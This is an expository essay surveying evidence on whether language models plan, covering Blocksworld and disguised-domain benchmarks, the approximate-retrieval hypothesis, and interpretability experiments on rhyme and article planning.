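A better response is to widen the range of problems. The block procedure is useless for loading trucks, and Katz and colleagues describe the field's aim as software that can solve planning problems it has never seen. Corrêa and colleagues used eight kinds of problem. Eight separate procedures might still cover those, but a planner that accepts any formal description of actions cannot have a separate procedure ready for every kind of problem. The result about universal plans also implies that no small, fast procedure is likely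 to work for every kind. However, no existing planner solves every kind of problem within practical limits either.

### How reliable, and on which problems

The criterion doesn't include a pass mark. Scorpion Maidu solved 65% of the 360 problems that Corrêa and colleagues generated, so with a pass mark of 90%, one of the best classical planners wouldn't count as planning. A user with a validator can tolerate failures, because the validator catches bad plans and the user can try again or use another planner. How much failure is acceptable then depends on the consequences of not having a plan.

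Even a success rate too low to be useful in practice can rule out storage. A table that holds a certain share of the problems in a family will solve about that share of a random sample. To solve just 1% of random twenty-block problems, a table would need more than 10²⁰ entries, even if problems that differ only in block names shared an entry, and no table could be that large.

This holds only if the test problems are spread across the family. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the test problems are supposed to have 7 to 20 blocks, but the designers limit plans to ten steps. Since moving a block takes two steps, no plan can move more than five blocks, which makes the problems much more like small ones than their size suggests. A planner might also get a respectable overall score by solving all the small problems and none of the large ones, so the size of the problems it solves matters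 more than the size of those in the test.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall coverage in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with repetitive patterns of action, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who judges planning by results can say that the model plans well in Spanner and poorly in Rovers. To answer with a plain yes or no, they would have to decide which problems count, and they can't decide that from the scores.

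## The view that a planner must solve unfamiliar problems

One way to test for planning is to count only unfamiliar problems. A system that has already seen a problem, or one much like it, may be repeating a stored answer, so solving it is weak evidence that the system can plan.

Kambhampati makes this point in his column for Communications of the ACM with a well-known interview question, "why are manhole covers round?" A good answer may have shown how the candidate reasoned the first time an interviewer asked it, but today it mostly shows that the candidate has studied collections of interview questions. Kambhampati thinks there is even more reason to suspect this kind of preparation when a language model answers well, because the model has no experience beyond its training data.

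### The approximate-retrieval hypothesis

Kambhampati hypothesizes that a language model produces a plan by drawing on patterns in its training text, without working out whether the plan will succeed. The retrieval is approximate because the model can combine parts of several plans and adapt them to the blocks or trucks in the question, instead of copying a stored plan. The result usually looks reasonable and is sometimes valid, but nothing in the process ensures that, for example, the robot hand is empty before it picks up a block. Kambhampati accepts that mathematicians also use patterns as shortcuts, but in his view, finding a shortcut is reasoning only if the system can also establish from first principles that the result is correct.

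He also distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan. A model trained on the web's wedding advice can list what a wedding involves, but an executable plan must also handle interactions between steps. For example, stacking block A on block B too early keeps B from going onto C. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that models guessed executable plans more often when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another. This supports the idea that the models had knowledge of the actions but struggled to assemble them.

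The proposed test uses unfamiliar problems because retrieval and planning should give different results on them. A system that works out plans from the rules needs only the rules, while one that relies on stored patterns should do worse as problems become less like its training data. To apply the test, researchers have to specify what is new about a problem.

### Four ways for a problem to be new

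A problem can be new in its details, size, vocabulary or rules. The answer table and the fixed procedure both solved the three-block problem without comparing alternatives, but these changes affect them differently.

| What is new | Example | Answer table | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | A different arrangement of three blocks | Solves it if it has the entry | Solves it |
| The size | Forty blocks | Fails | Solves it |
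| The names | "Pick up" becomes "a0" and "clear" becomes "p1" | Fails unless something translates the names back | Fails unless something translates the names back |
| The domain | Trucks that deliver packages | Fails | Fails |

A classical planner handles all four changes the same way, though it may need more time or memory for some of these problems. It reads the rules afresh for each problem and treats names as arbitrary labels. To rule out a recipe like the fixed procedure, researchers have to change the domain, which is also the hardest kind of novelty to guarantee.

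### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Most of the early evidence comes from changing the names in a problem. PlanBench, a collection of test problems from Kambhampati's group, includes 600 Blocksworld problems and a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names and leaves the logic unchanged. With arbitrary symbols, the rule for picking up a block might read: "You can do a0 to o7 if p1(o7), p2(o7) and p3 are true. Afterwards p4(o7) is true and those three are false." A reader can still follow the rule but can no longer picture a hand and a block.

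Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, list how many problems each model solved when its prompt contained no worked example:

| Model | Blocksworld, of 600 | Mystery Blocksworld, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 582 | 256 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

One worked example in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems to 26. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues took such results as a sign that language models were "more likely doing approximate retrieval of plans than actual planning". Llama solved nearly two thirds of the ordinary problems but under 1% of the disguised ones. This gap is larger than GPT-4's and fits their reading.

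The drop shows that these models depended on the names, but it does not show how they used them. Familiar names might help a model find a stored plan or help it keep track of the situation while it works out a plan. Words like "holding" and "on top of" already imply much of what the rules state, so a model without them has to track more arbitrary facts from step to step.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* describes an experiment that renamed Blocksworld terms in stages. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model never refused a problem, and its additional failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions did not hold. Malformed actions are notation errors, so some of the drop may have little to do with planning. Failed retrieval would produce actions with unmet preconditions, but so would poor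 tracking of the state of the blocks.

Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, solved nearly all the ordinary problems, and o1-preview also solved 52.8% of the disguised ones. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this as real progress but report that such models still failed on larger Blocksworld problems. They prefer to call the models "better generators", meaning that they guess correct plans more often but still need an external check. By then, PlanBench could provide little further evidence, because its Blocksworld problems were small and had been public long enough to enter training data.

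### New problems with the names removed

Corrêa and colleagues avoided both weaknesses with 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight competition domains. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. Its prompt contained the formal rules, the problem, a checklist of common mistakes, and two worked examples from other domains. They then repeated the test with every action, predicate and object name replaced by a random string.

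The problems were much harder than PlanBench's. The largest had 477 blocks, but no model is known to have solved it. A later paper says the models solved 477-block problems and produced plans of 1,194 steps, but in the original report, 1,194 is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan found by LAMA, a classical planner.

Replacing the names lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 245 to 231 but did not change the classical planners' results. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, slightly more than Gemini did with the names replaced. OpenAI's models gained this ability only recently. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 standard problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of them but none with the names replaced, and GPT-5 solved 205 standard problems and 152 with the names replaced.

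Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning tokens also show that it regularly identified the well-known problem behind the disguise in four domains, but never in the other four. For example, it could tell from the structure of the rules that a set of random strings described Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. Comparing the total results for the two groups gives a rough test of how much recognition helped.

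| System | All eight domains: standard → disguised | Recognised by Gemini 3.1 Pro (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | Not recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
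| Scorpion Maidu | 234 → 234 | 105 → 105 | 129 → 129 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer problems when the names were disguised, both in the domains it recognised and in those it didn't. If it had succeeded on disguised problems mainly by recognising them, its score should have fallen further in the domains it didn't recognise. In Transport, which it recognised, it solved four more problems with random names than with real ones. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is "not reducible to domain recall".

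That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is incomplete. A model can use a familiar pattern without naming it. Corrêa and colleagues' problems had new details, often new sizes and, in the second round, new names, but their rules came from eight domains that were public before these models appeared.

The other models relied more on names. When random strings replaced the names, DeepSeek-R1 lost 38 of its 50 solutions in the domains that Gemini recognised and 26 of 107 in the rest. Familiar wording may have helped it more in the famous domains, or those domains may be harder to follow in random strings. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning tokens on disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The names seem to have given it information that it otherwise had to work out.

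### "Compiling reasoning into retrieval"

Kambhampati and colleagues explain the success of reasoning models in a way that preserves much of the original hypothesis. Developers of a model such as DeepSeek-R1 give it questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each question, the program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model often produces on its first try an answer that it previously reached only occasionally. Kambhampati and colleagues call this "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". Compiling a program means translating it in advance so that a computer can run it quickly later. On this account, the checking program supplied the reasoning during training, and the model now retrieves the results.

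The account explains why reasoning models have improved most on tasks with automatic checkers. It also explains why the method works only if the original model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Training must also proceed in stages, because a model trained on problems of one size soon loses its ability to guess well on larger ones. Kambhampati had already made a similar argument in his 2023 column about fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. He wrote that enough fine-tuning on planning problems might raise the scores, but that this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory.

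This last step makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. If low scores show that a model retrieves, and high scores after training show that it retrieves better, then scores alone cannot count against the hypothesis. Whether other evidence could count against it depends on how "retrieval" is defined.

Large Blocksworld problems already rule out retrieval of whole plans, because no model could store enough plans. The 231 disguised problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved are strong evidence against retrieval of patterns tied to familiar wording. But retrieval might also include following a procedure that the model has learned for a particular domain, such as a recipe for stacking blocks. Neither result rules this out. If this is how a model solves problems, it will fail in domains it has not trained on, however well it does on new problems in the domains it knows.

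If "retrieval" covers everything a trained network does, no result could count against the hypothesis that language models rely on approximate retrieval, and the hypothesis would be compatible with the claim that they plan. Kambhampati and colleagues use the word more narrowly, since they write that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

### Testing a new domain

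Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested the prediction about new domains. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 40,000 problems with valid plans from ten competition domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. On 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase, it produced no valid plans.

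They also tried the kind of training that Kambhampati describes. After some initial training on examples, the model wrote several plans per problem, and a validator gave 1 point to a valid plan, 0.1 to a plan that ran but missed the goal, and -0.1 to a plan that broke a precondition. This version solved 78.1% of the new problems in the familiar domains and again none in the other two. Its plans in those two mostly met the preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned something general about how actions work, but not how to pursue a goal under new rules.

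In another experiment, they replaced all names with arbitrary symbols, chosen afresh for every problem, during both training and testing. The model solved all 100 disguised Blocksworld problems but still failed completely in the unseen domains. A system can therefore cope with meaningless names, as GPT-4 could not in the renaming test, and still be unable to plan outside the domains it knows. The model's performance also depended on how the plans were formatted. When the researchers trained it on plans without timestamps and brackets, it scored 4 out of 100 on Blocksworld, compared with 90 for the usual format.

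These results closely fit the idea of compiled retrieval, but they come from one small model and ten domains. Belcamino and colleagues think transfer might appear with a larger model or a much greater variety of domains. Frontier models meet both conditions, but their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell which domains are new to a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, may well have been trained on Rovers problems.

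One way to test a planner on an unfamiliar problem is to rewrite a familiar one so thoroughly that it no longer resembles the original. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) turned Blocksworld into a puzzle about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table becomes a root point R, the hand becomes a transfer point T, and an arrow from A to C replaces "C is on A". To unstack C from A, the solver deletes that arrow and draws one from T to C, which the rules allow only if no arrow leaves C or T. The puzzle has the same solutions as the original, but the prompt doesn't mention blocks or towers.

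In one set of problems, each tower held one block that belonged in the goal, and the number of these goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. LAMA reached its limit at about 25, while Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100. The novelty of the graph version made Gemini less reliable, but Gemini still found shortest plans, with occasional failures starting at around 90 and consistent failure beyond 150.

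A recipe could still explain much of this success. With one goal block per tower, a system can uncover each goal block in turn and then build the new tower from the bottom up. Gemini's reasoning on solved problems grew by about 47 tokens for each additional step in the shortest plan, as one would expect if it were following such a routine. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but its valid plans were roughly 25 to 35% longer than necessary. It seems to have kept using a method that no longer suited the problem. Bohnet and colleagues favour the view that the model simulates the effects of its actions, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out that it repeatedly applies a pattern.

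The other way to give a planner unfamiliar problems is to invent a domain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used five domains, two of them written for the study. The models read the rules in plain English, and a hidden formal version of the rules was used to check their plans. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems. This figure pools the new domains with the established ones, and the models, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were already old when the study appeared. Even so, a success rate this high would be surprising if the models could solve no problems outside the standard test domains.

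A more decisive test would use a domain invented after the model's training ended and that no simple recipe can solve. High scores there, across a range of problem sizes, would count against the idea that the model has learned one procedure per domain. Sokoban meets only the second condition. Moving one box can open or block the path of another, so no simple recipe works on every map. The 15 Sokoban problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, and the 14 it solved in disguise, may therefore be better evidence of planning than its perfect score in the repetitive Spanner domain. But the model recognised Sokoban through the disguise, and some of the maps had only a few boxes.

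### Long corridors and sliding puzzles

In other recent experiments, models failed on problems that look much easier. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues' *SokoBench* (2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, and performance fell sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

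The corridor offers no real choices, so the difficulty is writing exactly the right number of moves. Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to counting errors, which become more likely as the corridor gets longer. If a model has a 2% chance of losing count at each square, it will get through 10 squares 82% of the time but through 100 only 13% of the time. A further experiment supports this explanation. They gave GPT-5-mini access to a classical planner, so that it only had to describe the corridor correctly, but its results improved only modestly because it often got the length wrong. Miscounting the squares in a long corridor reveals little about the ability to plan.

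*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle that involves real choices. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. The models had to solve 50 puzzles without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when its prompt included examples of a simple search method. GPT-5-mini never solved more than 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

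Many attempts failed because of illegal moves, so Schepanowski and Ling ran another version in which a program tracked the board and listed the legal moves. The model only had to pick one each turn, with a limit of 50 moves per puzzle, and no 8-puzzle needs more than 31. No model solved any puzzle this way. They kept returning to earlier positions or chose moves that brought the tiles no closer to their places. Because the program handled the bookkeeping, this failure is much harder to blame on counting or notation.

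That result largely no longer holds for newer models. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on larger, four-by-four boards, some with blocked squares. Each model had to give its whole solution in one response, without tools. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board in every trial, including boards whose shortest solution has 60 moves.

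| Model | Solved when the shortest solution has 10–40 moves | Average extra moves | Solved when it has 50–60 moves | Average extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 8 | 100% | 71 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 99 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 31 | 67% | 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 28 | 64% | 182 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% | 19 | 10% | 130 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 20 | 12% | 145 |

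The averages for extra moves include only solved boards. On the longest boards, even Astra used more than twice as many moves as necessary. A memorised method that places tiles one at a time would produce such detours, since it always works but rarely gives the shortest solution. It would not explain why Astra's solutions to the easiest boards were close to the shortest.

The boards were also favourable, because Cheng and Ling could prove the length of the shortest solution only for boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile closer to its final position. In many ordinary sliding puzzles, the player must first move some tiles away from where they belong, much as the hand must put B on C before it can stack A on B. The perfect scores therefore show that the best models can keep a long plan valid, but not that they can solve puzzles that require such detours.

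The newest models still have trouble with less familiar tasks. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about spatial properties such as enclosure, separation and knots. People completed nearly 100% of the easy planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the full test, completed 82% of them and only 18% of the hard ones. It also answered only 76% of the easy reasoning questions correctly, so some of its planning failures may come from misunderstanding the situation.

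## The view that the goal must shape the earlier steps

On the view that the goal must shape the earlier steps, a system is following a plan only if its goal is among the causes of each step. For example, two robots might each walk a mile north every day. One works out each day's direction from the stored position of the North Pole. The other has no stored destination and only follows the rule "walk a mile north". Their tracks look the same for months, but on this view only the first robot is following a plan. If an engineer replaced the stored position with that of a town to the east, the first robot would turn.

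The same distinction applies to single steps. A system that takes block C off block A in the three-block problem has planned that step only if it does so because A has to move later.

Block problems are a poor test of this criterion, though, because the prompt states the goal. Even the answer table gives different steps when the goal changes, because it looks up a different entry. Researchers who apply the criterion to language models therefore mostly study goals that the prompt doesn't specify, such as the word that will end a line of verse. If that word affects the words before it, the network must already represent it in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. To test this, researchers have to find the representation and change it.

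### Why reading a future word is not enough

Researchers can sometimes predict what a model will write several words ahead by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations at an earlier position. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain information about the later word.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that being able to predict a model's future tokens with a probe is not evidence of planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs the same token, or that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but neither task requires a plan. Similarly, anyone can predict where the robot without a destination will be in a month. Probes also pick up information that a network never uses.

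Hanna and Ameisen's experiment illustrates the problem. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. Other researchers had trained probes to predict the animal before the model wrote anything, and had taken the probes' success as a sign of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with Llama-3 8B, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at picking the right animal from the four most common. They then replaced the activations at the end of the prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change.

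The sentences did not seem to prepare for a particular animal either. One described a "small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many animals. The replacement covered only one position in the text, so the models may have relied on other positions. But the information the probe found there evidently had little influence on the choice.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer kind of readout. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For one couplet, the descriptions indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end with "rabbit" before it reaches that word. Such descriptions are easier to interpret than a probe's score, but they don't show that the plan affects the words leading up to "rabbit". Anthropic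 warns that the descriptions can be wrong and tries to confirm them with other methods.

### Definitions that require a cause

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, a model that has read n tokens has a representation of a word or concept t that causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that t fits into.

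A model can represent a later word in advance, and rely on that representation to write it, without the representation shaping the steps before that word. When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was, in which case the representation did not shape that earlier step.

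In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) define planning in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network. Nainani and colleagues call a feature a future-token encoding if a later token is among the K tokens it most directly promotes (K is 10 in their examples).

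They then test for precursor influence by replacing h, the activation at an earlier position, with h − αW, where W is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. The model continues from there. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between that one and the later token changes, and the later token disappears from the output. They count a model as planning if a single feature meets both requirements, and as improvising if the feature matters only just before the later token appears.

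Nainani and colleagues require only that the intermediate words change, while Hanna and Ameisen require them to suit the planned word. Suppose that suppressing a "rabbit" feature produces a line that ends in another word but could have ended just as naturally in "rabbit". This result could pass the test for precursor influence without showing that the original line had prepared for "rabbit".

Nainani and colleagues are stricter in another respect, because they require the very next token to change. They also exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model might be copying it, and cases where the intervention produces nonsense.

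*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning in a way that makes preparation easier to measure. Under this definition, planning succeeds when a representation of the later word influences whether the model produces that word, and the intermediate words make it more likely.

### How "accountant" leads to "an"

The simplest experiments involve a single earlier word. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write an article before the noun, and the right article depends on how the noun begins. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an".

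Every model did well when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the middle two were right more often as size increased, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written the article or the noun, and they activate other features that promote "an". To check that this chain affected the output, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in examples the models had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. In examples the models had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help.

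Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". The models apparently output "a" by default and use the planned noun mainly to override that default. Correctly writing "a biologist" is therefore weak evidence that a model planned the noun.

A similar test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The smaller models often wrote "are 1", even though they always gave the right number when given the right verb. They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. The method worked less well in Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender. No model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the interventions did little because the models had few planning features to change.

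### Is choosing "an" too slight to be planning?

One objection is that the feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Holding them fixed made the effect much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those for writing an article. Another objection is that the network may treat "an accountant" as one long word that spans several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

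These replies support the claim that the later word influences the earlier one. A critic could accept this and still object that the only step to plan is a choice between two options, which a grammatical rule decides. We wouldn't ordinarily say that someone planned a sentence just because they used the right article.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument also applies to latent planning, but think it allows a simpler, heuristic kind. They point out that people plan ahead when they speak, even though their general planning ability is limited. A fixed amount of computation may be too little to solve a hard block problem but enough to prepare the next few words.

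If planning only requires a goal to influence an earlier step, the size of the step doesn't matter, and choosing "an" to fit the word that will follow counts as planning. The drawback is that much ordinary grammatical agreement then counts too.

The goal's influence can also be weak. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the larger Qwen-3 models the wrong verb, the models often changed the number to match it. For example, when several dogs remained but the models were given "is", they tended to write "1". A more demanding test would check whether a goal can guide several steps that could easily have gone differently, as in a line of verse.

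### Writing towards a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began, which suggests that the model didn't improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

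When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". The researchers also tried steering the ending from other tokens, but steering worked only at the newline.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line that ended in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line leads naturally to "green", even though the word spoils the rhyme. Changing the goal word also changed the words before it, as the criterion predicts.

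The evidence comes from a small number of poems, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of them. Either their tools missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in the Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines. The largest model they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, certain features made the network retrieve the sound it needed from the end of the first line. Boosting these features early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

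To test for planning directly, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and had the model supply it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the altered lines apparently led up to it no better than the original ones.

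The researchers did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word such as "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase around the word.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they computed a steering vector:

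v = 1.5 × (average activation for lines that rhyme with "pain" − average activation for lines that rhyme with "sick")

In most models, adding the steering vector v to the activation at a single token near the end of the first line made the new rhyme appear about as often as the correct rhyme does without steering.

Researchers tested for preparation by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". If the line's earlier words prepared for that rhyme, a model should complete it with a word that rhymes with "trick" unusually often, even without the first line. All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and they completed lines steered toward a new rhyme with that rhyme at similar rates. Steering also changed whether models used "a" or "an" when answering questions.

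Maar and colleagues call latent planning "a universal mechanism", whereas Hanna and Ameisen found that even their largest model seldom planned several tokens ahead. The difference may come partly from their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the missing word, and this strong steering could have hidden any small effect of the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed that steering, so their test could detect weaker preparation. Many models may therefore lean slightly towards a rhyme as they write, while few choose a word and write the whole line to fit it.

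### Where the rhyme takes effect

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this is weaker evidence of forward planning than it seems. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so altering the word's activations is much like changing the prompt. It would change the rhyme even in a model that improvises and looks back only when it needs one.

The newline that follows is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own. If changing its activations changes the rhyme, the network must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. *Where's the Plan?* compares the two positions in 14 models using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For instance, the researchers copied activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" into a run whose first line ended in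 "fright", then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". One resulting line was "and hoped that someone would appear".

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from patching all layers at once. At the newline, none of the other ten models exceeded 7%. Probes could read information about the rhyme there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B too, but replacing that information made almost no difference. Hanna and Ameisen warned about this gap between what a probe can read and what has a causal effect.

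When the researchers patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the influence of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the newline's influence rose to a peak of 63%. Most of this effect depended on five attention heads, which move information between tokens. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the peak is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, and in the smaller Gemma-2-9B, which the other study didn't test. Llama-3.1-70B lacks the mechanism, so size alone doesn't explain it.

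A model might still plan by using the required sound from the first line to choose each word of the next. *Where's the Plan?* cannot rule this out, because it measured whether the final rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words had prepared for it.

### Planning and improvising in one model

Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met both of their requirements. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so by the researchers' definition the model improvised, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned.

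The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Of 60 short programming problems it had solved, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the rest unclassified. In one problem, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began with the name of the list, "digits", while a feature for the later word "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with a different variable, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

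In another problem, the model had to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. It used the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature for the "2" in the last bracket made it write a recursive function instead, which gave wrong answers.

This second example is less convincing. A feature can count as encoding "2" even if the other nine tokens it most promotes are unrelated to the task, and Nainani and colleagues found some features like this. A common token such as "2" could match by chance, and suppressing a feature with several roles might disrupt the code through its other roles. Nainani and colleagues discarded cases where the output became nonsense, but a disrupted model can also write readable code that is wrong.

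They also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, from before its developers trained it to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, features for the correct "2" competed with features for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. A model can therefore meet this criterion for planning even when its plan leads to a wrong answer.

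Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models learn planning piecemeal, one task at a time, because standard training creates little pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting "accountant", so its mistake has no effect on what follows. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. However, the Sokoban-playing network that Bush and colleagues studied did learn by reinforcement, and researchers can intervene on its planned moves in much the same way.

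## The view that planning requires search

On the view that planning requires search, a system plans only if it generates alternative actions or sequences, evaluates them and chooses among them. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its line about the starving rabbit, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model had two possible endings available, and one of them shaped the line. The experiments don't show whether the model worked out where each ending would lead and preferred one, which is the most important question on this view.

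### Why something must compare alternatives

The case for this view starts with how fast the number of possible sequences grows. With K options at each of N steps, there are Kᴺ sequences, so doubling the number of steps squares the total. When ten blocks stand side by side on a table, the hand can put any of them on any of the other nine. That makes 90 possible first moves and 6,570 ways to make the first two.

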